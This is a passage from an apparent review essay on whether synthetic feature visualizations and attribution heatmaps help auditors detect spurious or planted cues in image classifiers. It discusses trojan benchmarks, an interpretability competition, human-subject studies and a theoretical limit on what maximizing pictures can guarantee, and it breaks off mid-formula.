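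The closest thing to a direct comparison is a survey by Singla, Nushi and colleagues. Crowd workers described 1,200 features using photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks, which are synthetic images, and then said which view had helped most. Of 5,971 answers, 43% named the heatmaps, 18% the feature attacks, 32% both and 7% neither. Feature attacks therefore seemed useful in about half of the answers, but this is only a preference, and nobody checked whether they made the descriptions more accurate.

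Wong and colleagues tested synthetic feature visualizations without example photographs of the feature. They took images that their simplified network had misclassified and showed annotators the visualization for the strongest feature behind the wrong answer, without naming any class. Annotators said that the pattern was present in the image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. People can evidently recognize in a photograph what such a visualization depicts. No group saw top-activating photographs instead, so the test doesn't show that visualizations are better than those photographs.

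To isolate what the synthetic pictures contribute, researchers would have to give one group of annotators photographs and heatmaps, give a second group the synthetic pictures as well, and score both groups against photographs of the cue alone. None of these audits reports such a comparison among its main results.

### Do newer models use the same cues?

Most of the networks in these audits are old. The newest ones that Neuhaus and colleagues scored date from 2023, and the cues still affected them, though less than they affected networks trained only on the standard ImageNet. The link between water and "snorkel" appeared in the 2019 atlas of InceptionV1, in the 2021 edits by Wong and colleagues and in UNBOX's 2026 search. The finding is therefore repeatable, but UNBOX searched a ResNet-50, a design from 2015, so its result doesn't show that current models share the link.

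Research on newer models has mostly moved to systems that take both images and text, and it tests other cues, such as SpurLens's kettlebell and yoga block for "dumbbell". *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 validated spurious patterns from tasks in which a model answers questions about a picture, and reports that training on synthetic examples of some patterns helps with others that the model hasn't seen. These models do pick up spurious cues, but it is an open question whether the feeder, the graffiti and the flag still mislead the models of 2025 and 2026. Testing this would take little work, since the 7,500 photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected are public.

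## When a cue is planted on purpose, do visualizations reveal it?

We can't tell how many cues an audit of an ordinary network has missed, because nobody has a full list of the cues the network uses. Neuhaus and colleagues found cues in 46 classes where an earlier search had reported nothing spurious, and another search might find more. To measure what an audit tool misses, researchers plant cues by training a network to use ones they chose. They then count how many of these cues people fail to find with the tool when they haven't been told the answer.

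*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether visualizations reveal planted cues, using twelve cues, nine visualization methods and 1,000 participants.

### Twelve cues in one network

Researchers tampered with a small share of ImageNet's photographs to plant cues, then trained a ResNet-50 for two passes through the dataset. Each cue leads the network to one wrong class, chosen at random. Security specialists call a planted link of this kind a trojan or a backdoor.

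Four of the cues are patches, such as a smiley emoji covering about a twelfth of the image. The researchers pasted each patch at a random position in one of every 3,000 photographs and changed the label. Four more are styles, which redraw the whole photograph in the texture of something else, such as elephant skin. The last four are objects already in the photographs. The researchers used a detector to find photographs containing a fork, for example, and relabelled them "cicada" without editing any pixels. Each of these object cues affected about one in 1,500 training photographs.

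Casper and colleagues consider the object cues the most realistic of the three types, because any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food classes in much the same way. The fork is therefore the planted cue most like the arm on the dumbbell.

Half of the patches and styles each work on only one class of photograph. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan" but should have no effect on a teapot. To teach the network this, the researchers also added the star to photographs of other things without changing their labels.

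### What people recognized

Four of the nine methods use activation maximization. They maximize either the output for the target class or the ten units in the last hidden layer that contribute most to it. They also differ in how they represent the image. The Fourier version adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image, as *Feature Visualization* did in 2017. The other version adjusts the weights of a small network, called a CPPN, that turns pixel coordinates into colours.

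The other five methods look for something that fools the network when added to a photograph. TABOR, which comes from security research, tries to reconstruct the hidden trigger directly. An adversarial patch is a small picture, optimized so that pasting it almost anywhere produces the target class. The two variants of "robust feature-level adversaries" generate the patch with a GAN, one by adjusting the GAN's internal activations and the other by retraining the GAN. SNAFUE searches 265,457 real images for those that the network represents most like the GAN's patches, then keeps the ones that fool the network best.

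Each participant saw ten pictures per cue and picked the cue from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods. The table averages the published per-cue results by type.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
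| Class output, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Class output, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| GAN patches, retrained GAN | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| GAN patches, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

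Participants averaged below 50% correct with every individual method. The Fourier pictures, a standard recipe, were no better than guessing. With a CPPN, pictures of the class output did clearly better than pictures of inner units. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks usually recognize a cue through a pattern across many units, and that looking at several units one at a time brings in distracting features. Unlike the audits that labelled inner features for ImageNet classes, this study gave participants no photographs or heatmaps to help with those distractions.

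The average of 47% hides how much depended on the type of cue. The best methods did well on objects and failed on styles.

| Cue | Network's answer | How often the cue works | Class output, CPPN | Best single method | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji (patch) | bullfrog | 95.8% | 97% | 97% | 70% |
| Clownfish (patch) | albatross | 93.3% | 75% | 93% | 73% |
| Green star (patch) | orangutan, on wallets | 98.0% | 73% | 73% | 55% |
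| Strawberry (patch) | goose, on red wolves | 92.0% | 1% | 69% | 35% |
| Jaguar (style) | vizsla | 98.1% | 21% | 35% | 12% |
| Elephant skin (style) | ice cream | 100% | 0% | 43% | 4% |
| Jellybeans (style) | ruler, on piggy banks | 96.0% | 1% | 45% | 7% |
| Wood grain (style) | capuchin, on ladles | 82.0% | 0% | 26% | 7% |
| Fork (object) | cicada | 30.8% | 83% | 98% | 88% |
| Apple (object) | bucket | 38.7% | 69% | 97% | 94% |
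| Sandwich (object) | cellphone | 37.2% | 25% | 100% | 96% |
| Donut (object) | spoonbill | 42.8% | 4% | 86% | 45% |

When the planted cue was a fork, 83% of people chose the right answer from the CPPN picture of "cicada", and 98% did with the best GAN method. Only 10% did with the Fourier picture of the same class in the same network. With the retrained GAN, 1% were right, which is far below chance, so its pictures must have resembled one of the wrong options. Yet everyone identified the sandwich with the retrained GAN. If an auditor uses only one method and sees no fork, this is very weak evidence that the network didn't learn the fork cue.

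For every patch and every object, at least one method worked well, but not always the same one. Showing people all nine methods together didn't fully solve this, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which row of pictures to trust. The combined score of 49% is within the margin of error of the best single method. For the strawberry, the extra pictures seem to have hurt, since 69% of people found it with the best method and 35% with all nine.

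The survey's multiple-choice format probably explains the higher style scores. TABOR's pictures for the jellybean style look roughly like random noise, but 45% of people chose correctly. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who had to choose picked the option whose texture was closest to the noise. Such guessing could have inflated other scores too. An auditor of an ordinary network has no list of eight options to choose from.

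They also ran the same test with CLIP in place of people. CLIP did worse than the people, and no method raised its average confidence in the right answer above 21%. Several newer audit tools use a model to interpret the pictures, though generally a more capable one than CLIP.

### Attribution methods on the same patches

The synthesis methods had to produce the cue without being given an image that contained it. Casper and colleagues made the task easier for attribution methods by supplying photographs that already contained a patch. They ran 16 methods on 100 such photographs, using the ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG-19, with the same patches planted. They measured how well each heatmap correlated with the position of the patch.

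The baseline for comparison was an edge detector, which marks outlines in the photograph without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and records how much the output changes, consistently beat it. Five other methods did better on average, but by modest margins.

This result is bad for attribution, though perhaps not as bad as it sounds. The measure compares the heatmap with a solid square, so a method that marks only the emoji's eyes and mouth gets a low score even if an auditor would spot the emoji immediately. Denain and Steinhardt, whose own test comes below, interpret the same result as showing that most of the methods could roughly locate the patch. The test covered only patches, so it doesn't show how well attribution would work on a fork, and it doesn't cover the case where an auditor has no photograph containing the cue.

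### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then opened the network to other researchers and offered prizes for two challenges. Entrants in the first had to beat the 49% record on the twelve known cues. In the second, they had to name four more object cues, which were kept secret. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* allowed one guess per cue, by any method.

A team led by Yun set a new record in the first challenge with a modified version of the retrained GAN. The second challenge is the better test because entrants had no options to choose from. The secret cues were a spoon (which the network labels "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag"). Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that two of the five entries named all four, two named three and one named only the spoon. Anybody would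 be very unlikely to guess "carrot" for a drum by luck. Naming the chair is especially impressive because that cue works on only 17.6% of photographs.

Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, was the entry closest to ordinary feature visualization. It optimizes pixels directly with very weak image priors and a diversity term. It came last of the four entries in the first challenge, but Tagade and Rumbelow guessed three of the secret cues and said "Christmas tree" for the potted plant. The low ranking may partly reflect what scores well in the survey. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had predicted that strongly regularized pictures would be useful, because the cues are things people recognize.

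Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the logit brought out the strong natural features of the class and tended to hide subtler ones, such as the planted cue. The toy network $\max(3o, 2c)$ hides its context in the same way. They therefore replaced the logit with a measure based on the direction of the response, but the natural features still tended to dominate. They doubt that the method would be practical for searching many classes.

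Both entries that found all four cues compared the tampered network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, does not produce images. It works like TCAV, but uses CLIP to get the direction for a word such as "carrot" without example pictures. It then ranks words by how much stronger their effect on the "drum" logit is in the tampered network than in a normally trained ImageNet network. Yun's team looked at where the tampered network's predictions differ from a clean network's.

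That comparison works for carrots and drums because a clean network doesn't link them. It wouldn't work for arms and dumbbells if the comparison network had also learned the arm from ImageNet. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet tend to share such cues, so an auditor looking for natural context may have no clean network to compare with. The entrants also knew that a cue existed and which four classes to examine.

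Another problem is that a planted object brings its own context. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) ran its reconstructed cues through a captioning model before a diffusion model redrew them, and the caption for the fork was "there is a fork that is sitting on a plate with a fork". The captioning model might have added the plate, but most photographed forks are near plates, so the network could also have learned "plate" when the researchers meant to teach it "fork". The researchers therefore know what they intended to plant, but not necessarily what the network learned. Patches don't have this problem, because they were placed on random photographs.

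Nobody convincingly found a style cue in either the original study or the competition. Casper and colleagues think either current tools can't interpret styles or people can't recognize them. Styles may resemble lighting, season or image quality, which also affect the whole picture.

### Do the pictures change when the network does?

A visualization could contain traces of a planted cue that people fail to recognize. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) avoided this problem by testing, without human judges, whether an abnormal network's visualizations differ from those of normal networks more than the normal ones differ from each other. Adebayo and colleagues have used similar tests on attribution methods.

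Denain and Steinhardt trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, and gathered 24 abnormal ones. Ten had drastic changes to their training, such as heavy noise, and most of those ten were noticeably less accurate. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six had backdoors, three had never seen one of the classes, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces. For the remaining four, the number of the correct class was printed as a spurious cue in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images.

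They tested four attribution methods and one kind of feature visualization, called a caricature. To make a caricature of a photograph $x$, they record the activations $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ and optimize a new image $x'$ whose activations point strongly in the same direction:

$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \langle f_\ell(x'),\, f_\ell(x)\rangle$$

The result exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in the photograph. If $z$ is the abnormal network's visualization of a photograph and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are those of the $n = 12$ normal networks, the anomaly score is

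$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

where $d$ is a measure of image difference that agrees fairly well with human judgment. A score near 1 means that the network looks like one more normal network. A method "detects" an abnormal network if its average score over 50 photographs is higher than that of every normal network. An ordinary thirteenth network would pass by luck about one time in 13.

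Caricatures detected all ten of the drastically altered networks. The table gives the number of subtler faults that each method detected.

| Method | Backdoor (6 networks) | Printed class number (4) | Blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
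| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures missed three of the four networks with a spurious cue. They did so again when Denain and Steinhardt used either of two other measures of image difference.

A second test measured how well each method detects images on which a network behaves oddly. The researchers mixed 40 ordinary photographs with 40 that carried the cue and computed the AUC, the chance that a random photograph with the cue gets a higher anomaly score than a random one without it. With this many images, an AUC from 0.4 to 0.6 could be luck. Caricatures at seven layers of each of the four networks with the printed number gave 28 AUCs, of which 25 fall in that range and only one is above 0.7. Integrated Gradients did much better on three of these networks, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.85.

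Integrated Gradients fell to 0.42 on the network whose training images all contained a number, which surprised Denain and Steinhardt. This may be because the 40 "ordinary" photographs, which had no number, were at least as unlike the network's training images as the others were.

They designed both tests to be easy, so that failing would mean more than passing. Real networks differ in far more than their random seed, and half of the backdoors affected 30% to 50% of the training data. For caricatures, though, I would put less weight on the failures than this suggests, 

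because the 50 photographs in the detection test had no number printed on them. A caricature exaggerates what a layer responds to in a given photograph, so it has little reason to show a number that isn't there.

Caricatures of inner layers can also entirely miss a network's reliance on a cue. Retraining only the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, changes that reliance but leaves the caricatures identical. A picture of the class output does depend on the last layer, but Denain and Steinhardt left such methods, which need no input photograph, for future work.

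### Cues of different strengths

Planted-cue tests from 2025 and 2026 have mostly examined tools other than synthetic pictures. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), the planted cue is a watermark that makes a network output "rook". The method learned six directions in activation space, and one of them detected the watermark. The area it marked overlapped well with the watermark's true area (the shared part was 85% of the two combined). This is a good result for finding directions, but a synthetic picture of that direction might still be unreadable.

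Other tests vary how often the cue appears in training, which is useful because natural cues vary in strength. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a patch to a growing share of the "dog" images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, and then puts the same patch on ships. As the share rises, the network misclassifies more of the ships as dogs, and the method's heatmaps concentrate more on the patch.

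*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also plants a cue, adding a watermark to zebra images used to train a network that tells zebras from horses. It then ranks 12 parts of the image by their importance to the network. With the watermark on 25% of the zebra training images, the watermark's average rank was already about 2.3, although adding it to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. With the watermark on all of them, its rank was 1.5 and accuracy changed by 50 points. The ranking therefore revealed the cue even when the network relied on it only slightly, but it hardly distinguished slight reliance from total reliance.

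Planted-cue tests also need a control model, because a tool may just point to whatever stands out in the image. *Feature salience* (2026) puts a watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs in one training set, and on half of each in a second set for the control.

### From forks and cicadas to arms and dumbbells

Casper and colleagues warn that planted links tend to be unusually strong, so they may be much easier to find than real faults. In the fork example, about one in 1,500 ImageNet photographs, or roughly 850, contained a fork and were labeled "cicada". The class has about 1,300 photographs of its own, so about two in five "cicada" training images were really photographs with forks. By comparison, the feeder appears in about 15% of "hummingbird" images.

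But a cue's strength isn't the only thing that affects how easily people find it. The object cues work on 31% to 43% of photographs and the patches on more than 90%, yet people found the objects more easily with the best methods. This may be because the network had learned the objects from varied examples, such as many different forks, rather than from copies of one sticker, or because the survey's options for objects were words rather than images.

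The random pairing of cue and class also helps the auditor. A GAN has no particular tendency to draw forks when generating an image that the classifier will label a cicada, so if a fork appears, the classifier is the likely reason. But a generator may draw arms with dumbbells anyway, so the good results for GAN patches on forks and sandwiches don't show that the same methods are reliable for context that fits the scene.

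Planted cues are also easier for viewers to spot. A fork in a picture of a cicada is obviously out of place, whereas an arm holding a dumbbell looks like part of a good picture of a dumbbell. People can notice the arm, as they did in 2015, but only if they ask whether it belongs there. The survey didn't test whether people would ask, because participants knew that the pictures were meant to show a cue and only had to say which one.

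Natural context might be easier to find than a planted cue in one respect. The planted fork triggers the cicada class even without a cicada, so a picture of the class can leave out the fork and still score highly. When object and context add to the same score, as in the toy network $3o + c$, the best picture contains some of both. Casper and colleagues accept that failing their benchmark may not be strong evidence against a tool.

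Some of their methods also find context that nobody planted. Using SNAFUE, the researchers found that pasting young children onto photographs of a "bicycle built for two" makes a ResNet-18 answer "tricycle". Children and tricycles do belong together in photographs. However, SNAFUE can only find cues that are in its collection of images, and it can miss those too. When the researchers added the four planted patches to the collection, SNAFUE ranked the right one in its top ten in only two of the four cases.

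A test closer to the dumbbell problem would plant context that suits the class. Researchers could train three classifiers, with arms in 50%, 80% or 95% of the dumbbell photographs and in half of the photographs of other objects. They could then show people the visualizations and ask what each network has learned, without giving them a list of options. The share of people who mention arms for the 50% network would be the false-alarm rate, and any increase for the other two would measure how well the visualizations expose the cue.

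## How can a visualization mislead an auditor who reads it in good faith?

An auditor of an ordinary network has to infer from a picture how the network will behave on photographs. The auditor may misread the picture. The picture may also be a poor guide to that behaviour, in which case careful reading won't help. Researchers have found evidence of both problems.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

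*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people can predict a network's behaviour from visualizations. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are the family of image classifiers that includes InceptionV1 and ResNet-50.) In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that weakly activate it. The images were either synthetic ones made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

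The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. Without any reference images they were close to chance, so the synthetic images did help a good deal. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% accuracy for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, as readers of many publications do, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

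People who already knew feature visualization, or at least convolutional networks, did not do measurably better than lay people. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels the researchers picked because their visualizations looked especially clear, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Using photographs as test images could give photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. That seems right for an audit, since the classifier will be used on photographs. A more serious limitation is that the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, because the researchers wanted to measure people's best possible performance. People would probably do worse on photographs with more similar activations.

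A correct answer also doesn't show that the participant knows what the channel responds to. If the photographs that activate the channel most strongly all show a bird on a branch, someone who thinks it detects birds and someone who thinks it detects branches will both pick the new photograph of a bird on a branch. An auditor looking for spurious context needs to know which of them is right.

### Covering part of a photograph

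Comments from reviewers and audiences about this gap led to a second study. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict how covering part of a photograph changes a unit's response. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over roughly a sixth of the image. They placed the square where it lowered the response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants looked at nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy they thought would activate it more.

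Predicting how a unit will respond when part of a photograph is covered tests whether a person can separate things that usually appear together. Suppose the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs' faces. If the unit responds only to the eye, covering the eye will remove most of the response, and covering the muzzle will hardly matter. If it responds to the whole face, covering the muzzle will matter too. Photographs can't easily show which is true, because eyes nearly always appear with faces. The same problem arises with a dumbbell and the arm that holds it. Optimized pictures should do better if, as *Feature Visualization* claimed in 2017, optimization separates what causes a response from what merely appears alongside the cause.

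The researchers tested five groups of 50 people online. Those who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 66 to 67% for those who saw other reference images and 60% for those who saw none. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the rest. So the synthetic images helped a little, but the study found no sign of the special advantage optimization should give. Combining five photographs with four synthetic images didn't raise accuracy either, although researchers often recommend looking at both.

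Rules that ignore the network did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible was right about 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform patch of pixels, such as blue sky.

The low scores may be partly due to the task itself. One group saw nine other photographs in which everything was blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit. Although these images showed participants what to look for, that group did no better than the others. Two of the researchers also took the test, and their accuracy was only 1 to 6% higher than the online participants'. People did better when the two squares differed more in their effect, and a few units were easy, such as one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern. For most units, accuracy was close to chance or just above it. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that a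 square of fixed size can't neatly cover whatever drives a unit. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that synthetic images have no advantage over photographs than for the claim that people learn almost nothing from either.

The rule about the main object also makes it harder to use such scores as evidence about context. Fel and colleagues tried the same kind of task with class outputs instead of inner units. In a pilot with 42 people, even those who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time. The square that lowered the response least was often on the background, so people could succeed by assuming that only the object matters. An auditor who makes that assumption will also be right about most photographs, but wrong when the model relies on the background, which is what the audit is supposed to find.

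### Have newer pictures helped people more?

Both studies tested the 2017 recipe, and later methods aim to produce images with statistics closer to those of natural images. For the main test of their method, MACO, Fel and colleagues moved the less harmful square onto a different object in the photograph or another part of the same object. This made the task harder, but it also removed the test of whether people notice when the background matters.

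The analysis covered 174 people and three networks. Compared with seeing no visualization, seeing MACO pictures roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when a transparency map faded out the less important regions, and multiplied them by about 2.5 without the map. The difference between the two versions wasn't significant. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right about 75% of the time with the masked pictures and 79% with the unmasked ones. The 2017 recipe did not differ significantly from no visualization. These results are encouraging for MACO, but the researchers had excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Some of them may have misunderstood the task, but the pictures may have misled others, and an audit tool's developers should want to count those failures.

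In 2025, Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches the network's activations to those for real photographs. They had 58 people rate how well pictures fitted a class name or a set of photographs, then describe other pictures in their own words. VITAL did better than the earlier methods on all three tasks. The free descriptions come closest to what an auditor does, and their median similarity to the true class name was more than 0.2 higher with VITAL, on a scale where an exact match scores 1.

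Scoring people's descriptions of a visualization by their similarity to the class name is a poor way to test whether the visualization reveals context. If a network recognized cows mainly by grass, the most informative picture would show grass, and a person who correctly wrote "grass" would get a low score.

Görgün and colleagues also ran a version of the covering task with 42 people.

| Method | Class outputs | Inner units |
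|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| 2017 recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The percentages for class outputs are consistent with 42 answers per method. If so, VITAL beat MACO by three answers. The questions were also evidently much easier than in 2021, when people with pictures from the 2017 recipe scored 68%. Without a comparison group that saw no pictures, it is hard to know how much any of these methods helped. Fel and colleagues' pilot shows that people can reach 83% without pictures.

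Neither the MACO study nor the VITAL study had a group that used natural photographs as references, so neither shows whether the newer pictures are better than natural photographs, the simple baseline that beat the 2017 recipe. MACO's pictures received low ratings for clarity in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 study, but those ratings don't measure whether people can use the pictures to predict anything.

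### Does the network treat the picture like a photograph?

A visualization can mislead even an auditor who reads it perfectly if it activates a unit by a different path through the network than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Don't trust your eyes* with a check that needs no human judges. If a visualization of the "cat" output explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same inner units as a photograph of a cat.

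They made ten pictures for each of ten randomly chosen classes, using the 2017 recipe and InceptionV1. In every layer, they compared the activations for these pictures with the activations for photographs that the network classified correctly. Their measure was the rank correlation, which is high when two images activate the same units most strongly and the same units least. They then rescaled it so that two kinds of photograph pairs mark the ends of the scale:

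$$S_\ell = \frac{r_\ell(\text{picture, photograph}) - r_\ell(\text{different classes})}{r_\ell(\text{same class}) - r_\ell(\text{different classes})}$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the average correlation in layer $\ell$. The last term in both the numerator and the denominator comes from pairs of photographs from different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. The first term of the denominator comes from pairs of photographs from the same class. The score is 1 if a cat picture is as similar to a cat photograph as two cat photographs are to each other, and 0 if it is no more similar to a cat photograph than an aeroplane photograph is.

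The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. A low score in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a useful picture can have different edges and textures from a photograph. But the scores stay low through many of the middle layers, where units respond to more complex patterns.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. This matters for an audit because an arm in an optimized picture may raise the dumbbell score through units that photographs of held dumbbells rarely activate. An arm in a photograph might then affect the score much less, or not at all.

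The conclusion is a little stronger than the result, because a picture can activate an unusual path through the network and still contain the right cue. For instance, Casper and colleagues' participants could often name a planted fork from synthetic images. However, those images were made with methods other than the kind Geirhos and colleagues tested, which is the standard way of building an image from waves. With that method, participants identified the planted cues no better than chance.

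Another possible explanation is that optimized pictures take an unusual route through the network because any strange input would. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues rebuilt the scale with less familiar photographs, some newly collected from ImageNet classes and others of objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar kind of object still activated more similar units than optimized pictures and photographs of the same class did. They infer that either strangeness isn't the cause or optimized pictures are far stranger than these photographs.

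The second possibility seems quite likely, and the control doesn't rule it out. The control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the original test compares an artificial picture with an ordinary photograph. A closer control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If those also scored near 0 in the middle layers, the result would be less specific to feature visualization, but it would still matter to an auditor, who wants to draw conclusions about photographs.

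### Realistic pictures can hide the cue

Making the pictures more like photographs would not remove the problem, because a realistic picture can also pass the check while misleading the auditor about context. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose one of its units responds only to grass, but the visualization shows a convincing cow on grass. The picture would activate the network much as ordinary cow photographs do, so it would pass the check. The auditor would see a cow with some grass around it, as expected, and might never suspect that the cow is irrelevant to the unit.

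Photographs of a class pass the check by definition, whatever context they contain. The check even favors including context. If most photographs of dumbbells show arms, a picture with an arm will activate the network's arm detectors as those photographs do, and will probably score higher than a picture of a bare dumbbell. Passing is therefore useful evidence that the network processes the picture normally, but no evidence that the object is the important part of the picture.

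VITAL can have this problem because it uses photographs of the class being visualized. An experiment by Görgün and colleagues shows how much these reference photographs matter. They mixed photographs from outside the class into the reference set, made new pictures of the same classes from the unchanged ResNet-50, and had CLIP try to name the class in each picture.

| Photographs from outside the class | Audited network names the class | CLIP names the class |
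|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The VITAL paper presents this as a test of robustness, and VITAL's images remain easier to recognize than those of the earlier methods. But the table also shows that the picture can change a good deal while the audited network and its answer stay the same. If foreign photographs can alter the picture, a background shared by nearly all of the reference photographs could alter it too.

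VITAL's attribution weights are meant to remove such background. Görgün and colleagues use them for inner units but leave them out of their main pictures of classes, which they describe as a trade-off between being easy for people to understand and being faithful to the model. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture made with the weights shows little more than the cap and the colour of the spores, which seem to be what the classifier uses, while the picture made without them shows a whole mushroom with its stem. The stem is at least part of the mushroom, but leaving out the weights could also keep background that the classifier doesn't use, such as grass under a cow.

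With the weights, VITAL can produce a useful lead about context. For the class "pineapple", Görgün and colleagues picked the three inner units that contributed most and drew a picture for each. The pictures suggested that the units detect groups of fruit, and many of the training photographs do show pineapples among other fruit. They read this as a sign of overfitting. The units may well respond to groups of fruit, but the pictures can't show whether the network would miss a pineapple on its own or wrongly label a bowl of oranges and bananas "pineapple". An auditor could check both with photographs.

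MACO is less likely to add context of this kind. It takes only the average strength of each wave from photographs, and those averages contain no information about whether arms appear with dumbbells. Its constraint could instead hide cues that look unnatural, such as a faint repeating texture. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to show a spurious feature, and that such a picture would score worse on the measures they use to compare methods.

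The MACO paper's own measurements show that the more natural pictures activate the class less strongly. With MACO's usual random cropping and added noise, the pictures reached an average logit of about 5. Without the cropping and noise, the average rose to 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs of the class. A measure of realism will give the more natural pictures higher scores, even when a less natural picture contains the cue an auditor needs to see.

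### What the highest and lowest responses can guarantee

The sanity check covers one recipe and one network, so another recipe might do better. Geirhos and colleagues also asked what any picture of a maximum could guarantee. They assume the auditor has more information than activation maximization usually provides. The auditor knows which input produces the highest possible response, which produces the lowest, and the values of both responses, and must use this information to predict the response to a new input.

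There is always a safe guess, which is the value halfway between the highest and the lowest. It can't be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of function, no way of using the pictures can guarantee anything better. Write $\Phi(f)$ for the two pictures and their values, and $D$ for any rule that turns them into predictions. For every function $f$ there is another function $f'$ of the same kind, with the same pictures and values, such that

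$$\max_x\ \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Suppose two units respond to how much of a dumbbell is visible. The first gives 0 until half of the dumbbell is visible, then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. Both give their lowest response, 0, when none of the dumbbell is visible and their highest, 1, when all of it is, so an auditor could receive the same two pictures for each unit. Yet when half of the dumbbell is visible, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction based on those pictures must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

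Their table of results lists tasks that require successively less precision from the auditor. The auditor must first determine the exact response, then determine it within a chosen margin of error, and finally determine only whether it is closer to its highest or lowest value.

| What the auditor knows about the function | Exact response | Response within a margin | Closer to highest or lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
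| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No | No |
| It never changes faster than a known rate | No | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
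| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means there is no guarantee, but some functions in the row may still be predictable. For convex functions, the proven error is only a quarter of the range, so knowing that a function is convex may help somewhat.

The row for a weighted sum of several inputs is the most relevant to context. Let the object $o$ and the context $c$ each vary from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

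$$f_1 = 0.9\,o + 0.1\,(1-c) \qquad\qquad f_2 = 0.1\,o + 0.9\,(1-c)$$

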